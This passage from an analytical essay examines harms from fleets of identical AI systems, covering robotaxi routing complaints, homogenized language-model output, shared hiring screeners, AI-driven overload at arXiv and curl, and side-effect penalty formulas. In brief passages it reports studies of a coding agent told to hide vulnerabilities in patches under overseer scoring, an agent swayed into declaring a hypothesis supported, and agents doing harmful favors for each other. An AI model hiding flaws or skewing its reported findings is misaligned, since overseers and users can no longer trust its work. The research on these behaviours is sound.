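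A commuter sued, and the state's transportation department joined the case. In August 2018, a judge struck down the closures in *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia* (Bariso, 2018) because they affected a state road and Leonia had not obtained the department's approval. The judge also ordered the borough to tell the app companies that the streets were open. Leonia passed revised ordinances the next month, but the department rejected them, and an appeals court upheld the rejection in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (2022).

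The appeal also raised doubts about what caused the congestion. The department's traffic counts confirmed that Leonia had complicated traffic patterns at rush hour, but the department concluded that drivers cutting through from the highways to the bridge were not the cause. Leonia was relying on a 1998 report, written long before Waze existed, and WNYC notes that drivers had used the borough as a detour for decades. The apps may have made an old problem worse, but the court decision cites no count that isolates their effect.

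In *Leonia's ban on commuter traffic along local roads*, Kelcie Ralph (2018), a planning researcher at Rutgers University, wondered why the borough had not made its streets slower instead. Narrower or one-way streets would have made the shortcut take longer and kept the apps from recommending it.

### Robotaxis that keep coming back

With robotaxis, one company controls both the policy and the cars, so it is easier to tell what sent them to a particular street. In October 2021, residents of 15th Avenue in San Francisco said that Waymo cars kept driving into their dead end, turning around and leaving. SFist (2021) reported that tourists and taxi drivers occasionally ended up there by accident, but the Waymos came many times a day.

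In CBS News' *Self-driving cars keep turning down a dead-end San Francisco street*, one resident said up to 50 cars came on some days, "literally every five minutes." At that rate, 50 cars would take just over four hours, so they may have come in bursts. Another neighbor said this had been going on for six to eight weeks, maybe more. The human drivers on board in case of emergency told residents that the car was programmed and they were just doing their job.

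GovTech reported Waymo's explanation that signs on Lake Street, part of a city program to limit traffic on residential streets, forced cars heading north on 15th to make a U-turn. The company said its cars were following the road rules. That explains the U-turns but not why Waymo sent so many cars up the street. CBS News did not report any change to the routing.

A larger case occurred in Atlanta in May 2026. Residents of Battleview Drive told WSB-TV that empty Waymos were circling in and out of their cul-de-sac, usually early in the morning. One neighbor estimated that 50 had come through between 6 and 7 a.m. the day before. Residents had first seen the cars about two months earlier, but the large groups had started only in the previous couple of weeks.

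A resident put a child-safety sign in the road, which blocked the cars from entering the cul-de-sac, and at one point eight of them were stuck trying to turn around. One car turning around would have been a minor nuisance, but eight cars with the same policy reached the same obstacle and got in each other's way.

The residents said Waymo had not responded to them, so they contacted their city council member, other representatives and the state transportation department. After WSB-TV asked about the cars, Waymo said it had already addressed the routing. It told ABC News that it had done so with its fleet partner, according to Good Morning America's *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta cul-de-sac* (2026). A WSB-TV crew saw only one Waymo around mid-morning, with a person in the driver's seat. This could mean that the fix had worked or that the cars came mainly at dawn.

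Waymo's statements did not explain which rule had sent the cars there. *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Cause Safety Concerns in Atlanta Neighborhood* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, attributes the incident to a "routing glitch" and mentions near-misses with pets. WSB-TV reported no near-misses, though it quoted a resident who was worried about children and pets. Without knowing the routing rule, we cannot tell whether the cars malfunctioned or followed a policy that was optimal for the company's objective.

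In Los Angeles, Waymos parked between trips on residential streets in Westchester, near the city's main airport. One resident said they appeared outside his house six to twelve times a day, sometimes at 1 or 2 a.m., with headlights shining through his windows and backup alerts sounding. His security camera recorded several of them trying to park in the same space, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents* (2026).

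Waymo said its cars park between trips to reduce congestion, save energy and reach riders faster, and that parking on the street reduces the miles they drive empty. One parked car does little harm, probably less than a car that keeps circling. But when the cars repeatedly park at the same curb, one household gets most of the noise, and neighbors lose parking that was already scarce. Some residents told ABC7 Los Angeles that the cars did not bother them.

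The resident complained to Waymo and to a city council member, who said the practice violated city law. Waymo stopped using that block, but the resident said other nearby streets were still affected. The council member said the company had agreed to stop this kind of parking throughout Westchester.

A company-wide decision can also change the traffic on many streets at once. In November 2026, California banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company then suspended freeway driving nationwide. Its cars had used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The whole fleet now drives mainly on local roads and minor state highways (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). If the routing policy favors a few shortcuts for trips that would have used a freeway, traffic could suddenly increase on some local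 streets.

### Why complaints do not give a rate

Waymo changed its cars' behavior in Atlanta and Los Angeles after residents complained, but a company that looks only at fleet-wide totals could easily miss such problems. In May 2026, Waymo was providing more than 500,000 trips a week. If 50 empty cars had entered the Atlanta cul-de-sac every morning, they would have made 350 visits a week, equivalent to about 0.07% of that total.

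News reports cannot show how often this happens either. Reporters have little reason to cover a street where two robotaxis pass each day and nobody minds, so the published cases are likely to be among the worst. Harm that nobody can see or hear rarely gets into the news, because residents will call the city about headlights in the bedroom at 2 a.m. but not about asphalt wearing out slightly faster than it should. Patents and product pages have a similar bias, since inventors and manufacturers describe the problems they think they can solve.

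Robotaxi companies know where their cars go, so they could count how often their cars pass along each block and compare this with the ordinary traffic there. A city's traffic counters can show that a street has become busier, but as the dispute in Leonia illustrates, it is much harder to tell from them which drivers came because of an app.

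## Language models in mass use: similar answers and overloaded institutions

Repetition by a language model is harder to notice than fifty robotaxis arriving in a cul-de-sac. If 50,000 people ask the same model for a birthday poem, each sees one poem, and only the company that runs the model could find out that the poems are nearly the same. Mass use can also do harm when all the outputs differ, because an institution that has to read them may not have enough people to do so.

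### Why sampling does not make copies independent

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights, the numbers that the developer sets in training, give every possible next token a score $z_i$. The program turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, which controls how much the draw favors high scores. Suppose the next word at a temperature of 1 is "river" with a probability of 80% and "thief" with 20%. The probabilities become 94% and 6% at a temperature of 0.5, and 67% and 33% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the program always picks the top token and the policy becomes deterministic. Chat products usually sample at a higher temperature, so the same question can get different answers.

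Copies of a language model sample their answers, so they don't all act identically the way copies of a deterministic policy would. But they share the same weights and so sample from the same probabilities, which limits how much their answers vary. If a million people ask for a metaphor and the model has an 80% chance of writing about a river, 800,000 of them will get a river, give or take a few hundred.

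*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how lopsided the probabilities are. The researchers took 100 open-ended questions that people had asked chatbots and put each one 50 times to each of more than 70 models, at a temperature of 1. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two embeddings usually lies between 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. For 79% of the pairs of model and question, the answers had an average similarity above 0.8, while answers to different questions scored 0.1 to 0.2.

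Changing models did not make the answers much more varied. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company gave the same nine-word answer when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reproduced the finding that a model's answers to the same question are similar, with an average similarity of 0.805 across 15 newer models. But they object to comparing these answers with answers to different questions, because two answers to the same question share a topic and a format and will score high even if they express different ideas. They found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers that did express different ideas, and 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. In the original data, about 61%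 of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, so the convergence is real but smaller than it first appeared.

They also counted ideas directly. Of 750 answers to a request for a metaphor about time, 80.5% compared time to a river. In 2,150 answers from the original study's models, the share was 90.2%. The rest contained many rarer metaphors, so the models can produce alternatives. Asking for something startling or different reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but did not significantly increase the number of different ideas.

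People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so some of this concentration may come from models accurately imitating people. Neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers they paid people for.

### Better stories that are more alike

People may ignore or rewrite a model's suggestions, so the variety that matters is in the work they finish. In an early experiment on this, Doshi and Hauser (2024, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. One group wrote alone, another could request one story idea from GPT-4, and the third could request up to five.

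Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI. Writers who could get up to five AI ideas received ratings 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (mainly whether the story could become a publishable book). The least creative writers gained the most.

The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the rest of its group rose by 0.87 points when writers could request one AI idea and by 0.72 points when they could request five. Stories that people wrote alone spanned only 8.1 points, so the increases amount to 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. A reader of two or three stories could hardly notice the shift. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer gains from using AI while the group produces a narrower range of stories. The robots on the lawn are in a similar position, since each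 saves time by taking the shortcut.

The effect was larger when AI did all the work. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 product ideas from students with 200 from GPT-4. Potential customers liked the AI ideas better on average, and an AI idea was seven times as likely to rank in the top 10%. But the AI ideas were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.41 to 0.43, compared with 0.22 for the students' ideas. Most of this gap remained after a language model reworded all 400 ideas, so it was not mainly a difference in style.

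Terwiesch and colleagues found less variety in ideas produced with language models in all five datasets they examined, including their own. The effect ranged from small (0.38 standard deviations) to very large (5.54). These datasets used GPT-3 and GPT-4, but newer models produced more varied ideas, though still less varied than people's.

Comparing one model with many people is the right way to assess a fleet of model copies, because a single model can replace many people who would each have had different ideas. The comparison does not show that a model is less inventive than a person, since 200 ideas from a single student might also resemble one another.

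In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) ran two trials in which people could use a chatbot however they liked, one with 200 people writing stories and one with 400 writing product pitches. The AI's first full drafts were on average 43% more similar to each other than the texts people submitted, so editing restored much of the variety. But on 19 of 28 tests, the AI-assisted texts were still significantly more alike than texts by people working alone. Paying for originality instead of technical quality made the assisted pitches more varied on six of seven measures, but it had no significant effect in the smaller story trial.

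### How variety changes as more people use the same model

Experiments like these compare groups with and without AI, but in practice only some people use a given model. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, derived how variety depends on their share. They define the diversity of a collection as the average difference between two works picked at random. If a fraction $x$ of people use the model, both works come from users with probability $x^2$, both come from non-users with probability $(1-x)^2$, and otherwise the pair is mixed. The diversity is therefore

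$$D(x)=(1-x)^2D_H+x^2D_A+2x(1-x)D_{HA}$$

$D_H$ is the average difference between two works people made without AI, $D_A$ is the average difference between two AI-assisted works, and $D_{HA}$ is the average difference between a work made without AI and an AI-assisted one. This is a kind of damage curve, with AI adoption in place of the number of passes.

Suppose $D_H$ is 0.6 and $D_A$ is 0.3. The path between them depends on how much AI-assisted work differs from other work:

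| Share of people using the model | Diversity if $D_{HA}=0.6$ | Diversity if $D_{HA}=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In the middle column, the loss of diversity is $0.3x^2$, so the damage accelerates as adoption grows. The first few users do almost no harm, because there are few other users' works for theirs to resemble. On a worn trail, by contrast, another walker makes the least difference once traffic is heavy. In the right-hand column, the first users even add variety, because their work differs from everyone else's. In that case, a trial at 20% adoption would find a benefit, although full adoption would cut diversity in half.

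Nguyen and colleagues collected 50 works for each of eight short tasks in each of 11 settings, then simulated AI adoption by mixing works from different groups. Diversity fell fastest when they assumed that people copied the AI's answer. It fell less when the AI supplied ideas and people wrote the final text. Using five models and many personas (descriptions of a character for the model to adopt) also reduced the loss in most settings, and on several curves diversity peaked at partial adoption. The researchers did not observe people choosing whether to use AI, so the curves leave out any tendency for people to copy one another.

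The formula may help explain an experiment with the opposite result. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), people saw a few example ideas before proposing new uses for an object. When the examples included AI ideas alongside human ones, people's own ideas became more diverse, and their average creativity did not change. AI was one influence among several in this experiment, much as it is in a population with low adoption.

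*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by giving writers plots from ten different AI personas, 300 in all. Their stories were about as diverse as those of people working alone. The researchers suggest that the loss of variety may come from deploying AI uniformly rather than from a limit of the technology.

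Coding agents, which write and run programs on their own, can also vary a lot from run to run. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave Codex and Claude Code data that 73 research teams had already used to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Each agent did the task 20 times. Codex's methods were about as diverse as the human teams', and Claude Code ran nearly three times as many analyses as Codex.

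When the researchers told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs in which it declared support rose from 10% to 90%, while the estimates hardly changed. If a company gave such an instruction to every copy of a model, the copies could all report the same conclusion even if their methods varied.

### Has public writing become more alike?

Outside experiments, the evidence is weaker, partly because a common measure of similarity can rise with text length. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, re-examined Liu's earlier finding that conservative users of a Reddit forum began writing more similar comments after late 2022, around the time ChatGPT appeared. They cut 20,000 comments to their first 10 words and then to their first 150. With the embedding model from the original study, average similarity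 was 0.904 for the short versions and 0.968 for the long ones. This difference is eight times the change Liu originally reported.

Conservative users' comments got shorter until 2022. When they stopped getting shorter, they appeared to suddenly start becoming more similar. Liu and Shu tested whether comment length explained this by replacing each comment with a random one of about the same length, which reproduced 81% of the reported difference between conservatives and liberals. The same test fully reproduced an apparent convergence in 575,000 answers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

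The problem is less serious for experiments that fix the length of the texts, and Liu and Shu treat Doshi and Hauser's effect as real. The problem mainly undermines claims that whole websites have converged since ChatGPT.

Other field studies find that writing has become more similar in some ways but not in others. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction and found that vocabulary became more varied. But between 2021 and 2025, papers shared four-word phrases about a tenth more often than in the preceding decade, even with AI-related terms removed.

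*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that after ChatGPT's release, programmers rapidly converged on 42 as their random seed, an arbitrary number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. The syntax of their submissions also became more alike, but without a comparable loss of variety in meaning. A shared seed does little harm in most programs, so this convergence shows that a model's habits can spread, but not that anything valuable was lost.

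Randomized experiments show that AI assistance can make people's work more alike, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much variety it has removed from public writing.

### One screening model, ten employers

Similar outputs do more obvious harm when they are decisions about people. Suppose ten employers each use a screener that wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants, and 1,000 qualified people apply to all ten. If the employers share one deterministic screener and the same criteria, the same 200 people are rejected from all ten jobs. If the screeners err independently, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million.

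Both cases produce 2,000 wrong rejections, but they fall on different people, just as zero wander leaves the total damage to a road unchanged but puts all of it on one strip. With independent screeners, a typical applicant gets two wrong rejections and eight chances of a job, whereas a shared screener wrongly rejects 200 people all ten times and the other 800 never. If a first rejection is an inconvenience and a tenth means long unemployment, the shared screener does far more harm with the same error rate.

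Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, call many decision-makers' reliance on the same algorithm "algorithmic monoculture". They show that employers who share an algorithm can make worse hiring decisions as a group, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own judgment. When two firms hire in turn from the same ranking, the second firm is subject to the same mistakes as the first. If it evaluated candidates separately, it would have another chance to spot a good candidate the first firm had missed.

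Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, coined the term "outcome homogenization" for when the same people get the same bad outcome from every decision-maker. They measure it by comparing how often all the systems fail a person with how often this would happen if their errors were independent. They found that systems with shared training data reliably produced more homogeneous outcomes, but results were mixed for systems built on the same underlying model.

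*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) draws on records of about 4 million real applications to 156 employers, all of which used screening models from the company pymetrics. The models scored how applicants played a set of online games and were not language models. An applicant's stored results could count toward later applications for almost a year. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications, and usually no human considered those further.

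Among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% for all ten. If each application had an independent 41.8% chance of failure, the figure would be 0.016%, or about one person in 6,000. That comparison exaggerates the effect of the shared vendor, because some positions are harder to get and people who keep failing have more reason to keep applying. Still, Bommasani and colleagues also found more universal rejection than chance would predict. But in an earlier study that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large firms, the assumption that firms decided independently predicted the rate of universal rejection very accurately.

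Because the models are deterministic, the researchers could calculate how each applicant would have fared at every position. Every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least one model. But applicants would have to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

### How often models make the same mistake

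Employers who buy language models from different companies would still get correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. In every pair of models in the first set and 97.5% of pairs in the second, when both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. More accurate models had more errors in common, so the correlation may get stronger as employers switch to better models.

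*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random among the three wrong options. A majority vote can't correct an error that most models share. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

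Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because a tempting wrong answer may mislead people too. Both results show that models' errors are far from independent, but neither includes a comparable figure for human experts. We therefore can't conclude from them that models' errors are more correlated than those of the people the models might replace.

Philosophers and economists also disagree about how bad monoculture is. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that monoculture raises the risk of systemic exclusion. It also argues that monoculture has mixed effects on people's control over their own prospects, because a shared algorithm can make it harder to work toward a better outcome but can also make the system too easy to game. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss of total welfare in one model of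 a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk overall. However, a small total loss can still include a large loss for a few people, as with the 200 applicants in the example.

### When the volume is the problem

Forty thousand research papers can overwhelm a team of moderators even if no two are alike, because the backlog grows whenever papers arrive faster than the moderators can check them. Each author sees no harm in sending one more paper.

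Something like this happened at arXiv, which posts research papers before peer review. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), arXiv announced a limit of two submissions per person per month from October 1, which it described as a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope." According to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, November 2026), submissions rose another 4% in October to 42,152, a record at the time.

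A limit on each person doesn't limit the total, because more people can submit. If 950 people submit one paper a month and 50 submit five, the total is 1,200. A cap of two per person cuts that to 1,050. If AI then helps another 200 people write one paper each, the total rises to 1,250, more than before the cap, without anyone breaking the rule. The actual October figure isn't proof that the cap failed, because submissions might have risen even more without it.

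The share of the growth due to AI tools is also uncertain. The monthly totals don't separate papers that a model wrote from papers that people wrote with little or no help. AI has also become a larger research field, so researchers would have written more papers about it anyway. Still, the timing and the moderators' observations make it likely that AI tools contributed a good deal.

Other measures target particular papers. 404 Media reported in May 2026 that arXiv would ban researchers for a year if they submitted AI-generated "slop." SocArXiv, a similar service for the social sciences, stopped accepting most papers about AI in November 2025. The pause lasted about three months and was partly meant to ease pressure on moderators, according to SocArXiv's director (Cohen, 2026). It applied to papers about AI regardless of who or what wrote them, so it also kept out careful work by people.

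Crawlers put a different kind of load on websites. These programs download pages in bulk, often to collect training data for AI. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (2025) that the bandwidth it used for images and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of crawlers. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the traffic that takes the most resources to serve.

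The difference arises because people tend to read the same popular pages, and Wikimedia keeps copies of these in data centers near its readers. Crawlers also fetch obscure pages, which must come from the main data centers and cost more to serve. The crawlers would therefore be cheaper to serve if their requests were more repetitive. AI's share is better established here than at arXiv because Wikimedia can use server records to distinguish much of the automated traffic from human readers, although not every bot collects data for AI.

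Volunteers who maintain open-source software have much less capacity than Wikimedia, so a few reports can overload them. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, wrote that the project was receiving about two reports of security flaws a week, and that three or four people typically examined each one for half an hour to several hours. He judged about 20% of that year's reports to be AI slop. A language model can produce a plausible report in a minute, but the maintainers have to study the code to find out that the flaw does not exist.

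Only about 5% of the reports described a real vulnerability. That leaves roughly three quarters that were wrong or unimportant but not recognizable as AI slop. People, some of them hoping for a reward, may therefore have caused much of curl's burden. Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, which removed that incentive for both human and AI-assisted reporters.

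## How existing impact measures score a repeated action

Curl's maintainers and the residents of Leonia responded to harm that had already built up. A designer who uses an impact measure tries to prevent side effects in advance, by making the agent pay for changing the world. Most proposals fit a general form that Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, set out:

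$$R(s_t)=R_{\text{spec}}(s_t)-\lambda\,d(s_t,b_t)$$

$R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward the designer specified for the task, $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $b_t$ is the baseline, and the deviation $d$ measures how far $s_t$ is from $b_t$. The weight $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for a given deviation. It also converts units, because the reward might measure minutes while $d$ measures damaged lawn.

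Subtracting a penalty is more flexible than forbidding changes outright. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares an agent that would break a vase to save a little time with one that has to break eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable penalty weight $\lambda$, the penalty outweighs the time saved but not the value of the omelette.

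### Three baselines

As Amodei and colleagues warned, an agent with the starting-state baseline will resist every change, whoever causes it. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish toward a hungry person, and a robot with this baseline has a reason to take the dish away.

The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the robot incurs no penalty for leaving the sushi alone. But if the robot's task is to rescue a vase before it falls off the end of the belt, an intact vase counts as a deviation, because the vase breaks in the inaction world. After collecting its reward, the robot can lower its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

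*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove this incentive. With this baseline, the software compares each action with doing nothing for that one step from the present state. Once the vase is safe, its safety is part of the baseline. Because some effects take time, the software can also predict what would happen if the agent did nothing further after either choice, and compare the results. Researchers call these predictions inaction rollouts.

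Krakovna later came to oppose the stepwise baseline. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna described a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. The open door immediately becomes part of the baseline, so the robot is penalized for closing it, even though wind might knock something over in the house if the door stays open.

When a robot repeatedly crosses a lawn, the baseline determines whether an impact measure counts wear from earlier crossings. On the tenth crossing, a measure with an inaction baseline compares the lawn with how it would be after no crossings, while one with a stepwise baseline compares it with how it would be after nine.

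### Three measures of deviation

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed comparing the world with one in which nobody ever managed to turn the AI on. They imagine that the "on" signal travels through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let $X$ be the event that the signal arrives and $\neg X$ the event that it doesn't. The AI then maximizes $U=u-\mu R$, where $u$ is its success at the task, $\mu$ plays the role of $\lambda$, and $R$ is the penalty:

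$$R=\max_{w}\,\big|P(V_w\mid X)-P(V_w\mid \neg X)\big|$$

$V_w$ is a long list of facts about a possible world $w$, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using millions or billions of them, so that an AI would be unlikely to take over the world without changing some. $R$ is the largest difference that the AI's presence makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. If the only fact on the list were whether the lawn is bare, and the robot's presence raised the probability of a bare lawn from 10% to 30%, $R$ would be 0.2.

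Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, counts lost options. In its simplest version, let $\text{reach}(x,y)$ be 1 if the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$, and 0 if it can't. With $|S|$ possible states, the deviation is

$$d(s_t,b_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s}\max\big(\text{reach}(b_t,s)-\text{reach}(s_t,s),\,0\big)$$

Suppose a room has ten places where a robot can stand and two vases, each intact or broken, which makes 40 states. Breaking one vase puts 20 of them out of reach, so $d$ is 0.5, and breaking both puts 30 out of reach, so $d$ is 0.75. A simpler measure that depends only on whether the robot can get back to the baseline would give 1 in both cases, so a robot that had broken one vase would have no reason to spare the other.

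Turner and colleagues call their measure attainable utility preservation. The designer adds a set of auxiliary goals, and the agent pays for changing how well it could achieve them:

$$\text{penalty}(s,a)=\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could expect on goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Suppose two goals are each worth 10 if the agent does nothing, and an action lowers one to 4 and raises the other to 12. The penalty is (6 + 2)/20, or 0.4. The penalty counts gains as well as losses, partly so that an agent is penalized for disabling its own off-switch.

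The auxiliary goals need not resemble anything the designer cares about. In tests on small grids, Turner and colleagues found that five randomly generated goals were enough to make the agent avoid a side effect. They take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve others. In one grid, an agent could reach its goal fastest by pushing a box into a corner, where the box would be permanently stuck. When Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability and attainable utility on this grid, both measures made the agent take a slightly longer route that left the box movable.

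### Penalties for language-model agents

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility preservation to language models. Instead of auxiliary goals, they use overseers, which can be weaker models or any other program that gives an action a score $q_i$. The penalty adds up how far these scores differ from the scores for a cautious default action $a_0$:

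$$\Delta(s,a)=\sum_i\big|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

The system picks the action with the highest value of $U(s,a)-\lambda_t\,\Delta(s,a)$, where $U$ is the main agent's own rating. It then adjusts the weight according to what happened:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

The loss $\ell_t$ is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The system becomes more cautious after a harmful action and slightly less cautious after a harmless one. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm is at most $\alpha$ if the default action is safe and the overseers' scores can distinguish other actions from it.

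A test of the method used 300 real software problems. A coding agent wrote three patches for each, and the most thorough patch had a 50% chance of carrying a vulnerability that the agent was told to hide. Without a penalty, the system deployed an unsafe patch 55% of the time and solved 29% of the problems. With $\alpha$ at 5%, it deployed an unsafe patch 5.0% of the time but solved only 14.3% of the problems, barely more than the 12% it solved by always choosing the quickest patch.

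*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes another recent use of a penalty. Language-model agents did favors for one another, some of which harmed an absent team. Penalizing harmful favors cut the rate of harm among favors set up as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also granted fewer favors, 70.5% instead of 77.5%.

### Twenty robots on one lawn

The grid tests involve one penalized agent and harm that happens in a single step. The calculations below apply the published formulas to a fleet, so they are inferences, not results from these papers.

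Suppose a lawn stays green until the 100th crossing, then goes bare and does not regrow. Twenty robots each cross it once a day for ten days, for a total of 200 crossings. A single robot on its own would make ten crossings and leave the lawn as green as if it had made none, so its penalty would be zero.

The penalty is also zero in the fleet. Without any one robot, the other 19 still make 190 crossings, so the lawn is bare either way and that robot's marginal effect is zero. This is true of every robot, so the 20 penalties add up to zero even though the fleet has destroyed the lawn.

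All three measures show that this robot makes no difference to the lawn when they compare the two worlds after ten days. In Armstrong and Levinstein's formula, the probability of a bare lawn is 1 whether or not someone turned on this particular robot. In relative reachability, states with a green lawn are unreachable in both worlds. In attainable utility preservation, the attainable value for the goal of keeping the lawn green is zero in both worlds.

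Marginal penalties can also be much too high. The results for fleets of different sizes, with 1 standing for the complete loss of the lawn, are:

| Robots | Crossings | Crossings without one robot | Actual damage | Sum of all penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 90 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 1 | 10 |
| 11 | 110 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 200 | 190 | 1 | 0 |

With exactly ten robots, the lawn would survive if any one of them stayed away, so each robot is penalized for losing the entire lawn. Adding an eleventh robot removes every penalty, because the lawn would then be lost even if any one robot stayed away.

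A measure that compares the two worlds continuously would do slightly better. If crossings are evenly spaced, 20 robots wear the strip bare in 5 days and 19 robots in 5.26 days, so the measure penalizes each robot for making the strip bare about six hours sooner. If the strip then stays bare for 100 days, the penalties for all 20 robots together cover about five of those days.

### When damage is a matter of degree

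Real grass thins gradually, so one robot more or less usually makes some difference. Let $D(N)$ be the damage that $N$ robots do. Each robot's marginal effect is $D(N)-D(N-1)$, and all the penalties together recover this share of the true damage:

$$\frac{N\,[D(N)-D(N-1)]}{D(N)}$$

For 20 robots, the result depends heavily on the damage curve:

| Damage curve | $D(N)$ | Damage from 20 robots | One robot's penalty | Share recovered |
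|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | $N$ | 20 | 1 | 100% |
| Saturating | $\ln(N+1)$ | 3.04 | 0.049 | 32% |
| Accelerating | $N^2$ | 400 | 39 | 195% |

The total is right only when damage is proportional. For saturating damage, the usual pattern for trampled plants, the shortfall grows with the fleet. With a million robots, the logarithmic curve would recover only 7% of the total. A curve that levels off more sharply, such as the saturating curve used earlier to compare one lane with four, would recover 8% with only 20 robots.

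A marginal penalty can be correct for one robot and still lead to a bad result for the fleet. If damage follows the saturating curve and the time each robot saves by crossing is worth 0.1 units of damage, every robot crosses, because its penalty is only 0.049. Together they save 2 units' worth of time and do 3.04 units of damage, so the fleet would do better if every robot stayed off the lawn. But if only one robot stayed off, the result would be worse, because it would give up 0.1 units' worth of time to prevent 0.049 units of damage.

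With accelerating damage, identical robots have the opposite problem. Suppose crossing the lawn is worth 30 to each robot. The net benefit is highest when 15 robots cross, at 450 − 225 = 225. If all 20 cross, the net benefit is 200. Each of the 20 then faces a penalty of 39, more than the crossing is worth, so a robot that expects the others to cross will choose the pavement. But copies of a deterministic policy all make the same choice, so none of them crosses and the fleet loses the entire 200. People who decided one after another could settle at 15.

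If each crossing is compared with the lawn as the previous crossing left it, the increases in damage add up to the final damage, whatever the shape of the curve. *Low impact agency* describes a similar penalty, whose total over a run depends only on how the final state compares with the baseline. With threshold damage, though, the robot whose crossing reaches the threshold still receives the entire penalty, and whether that would be fair is as much a moral question as a technical one.

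### One robot that counts its crossings

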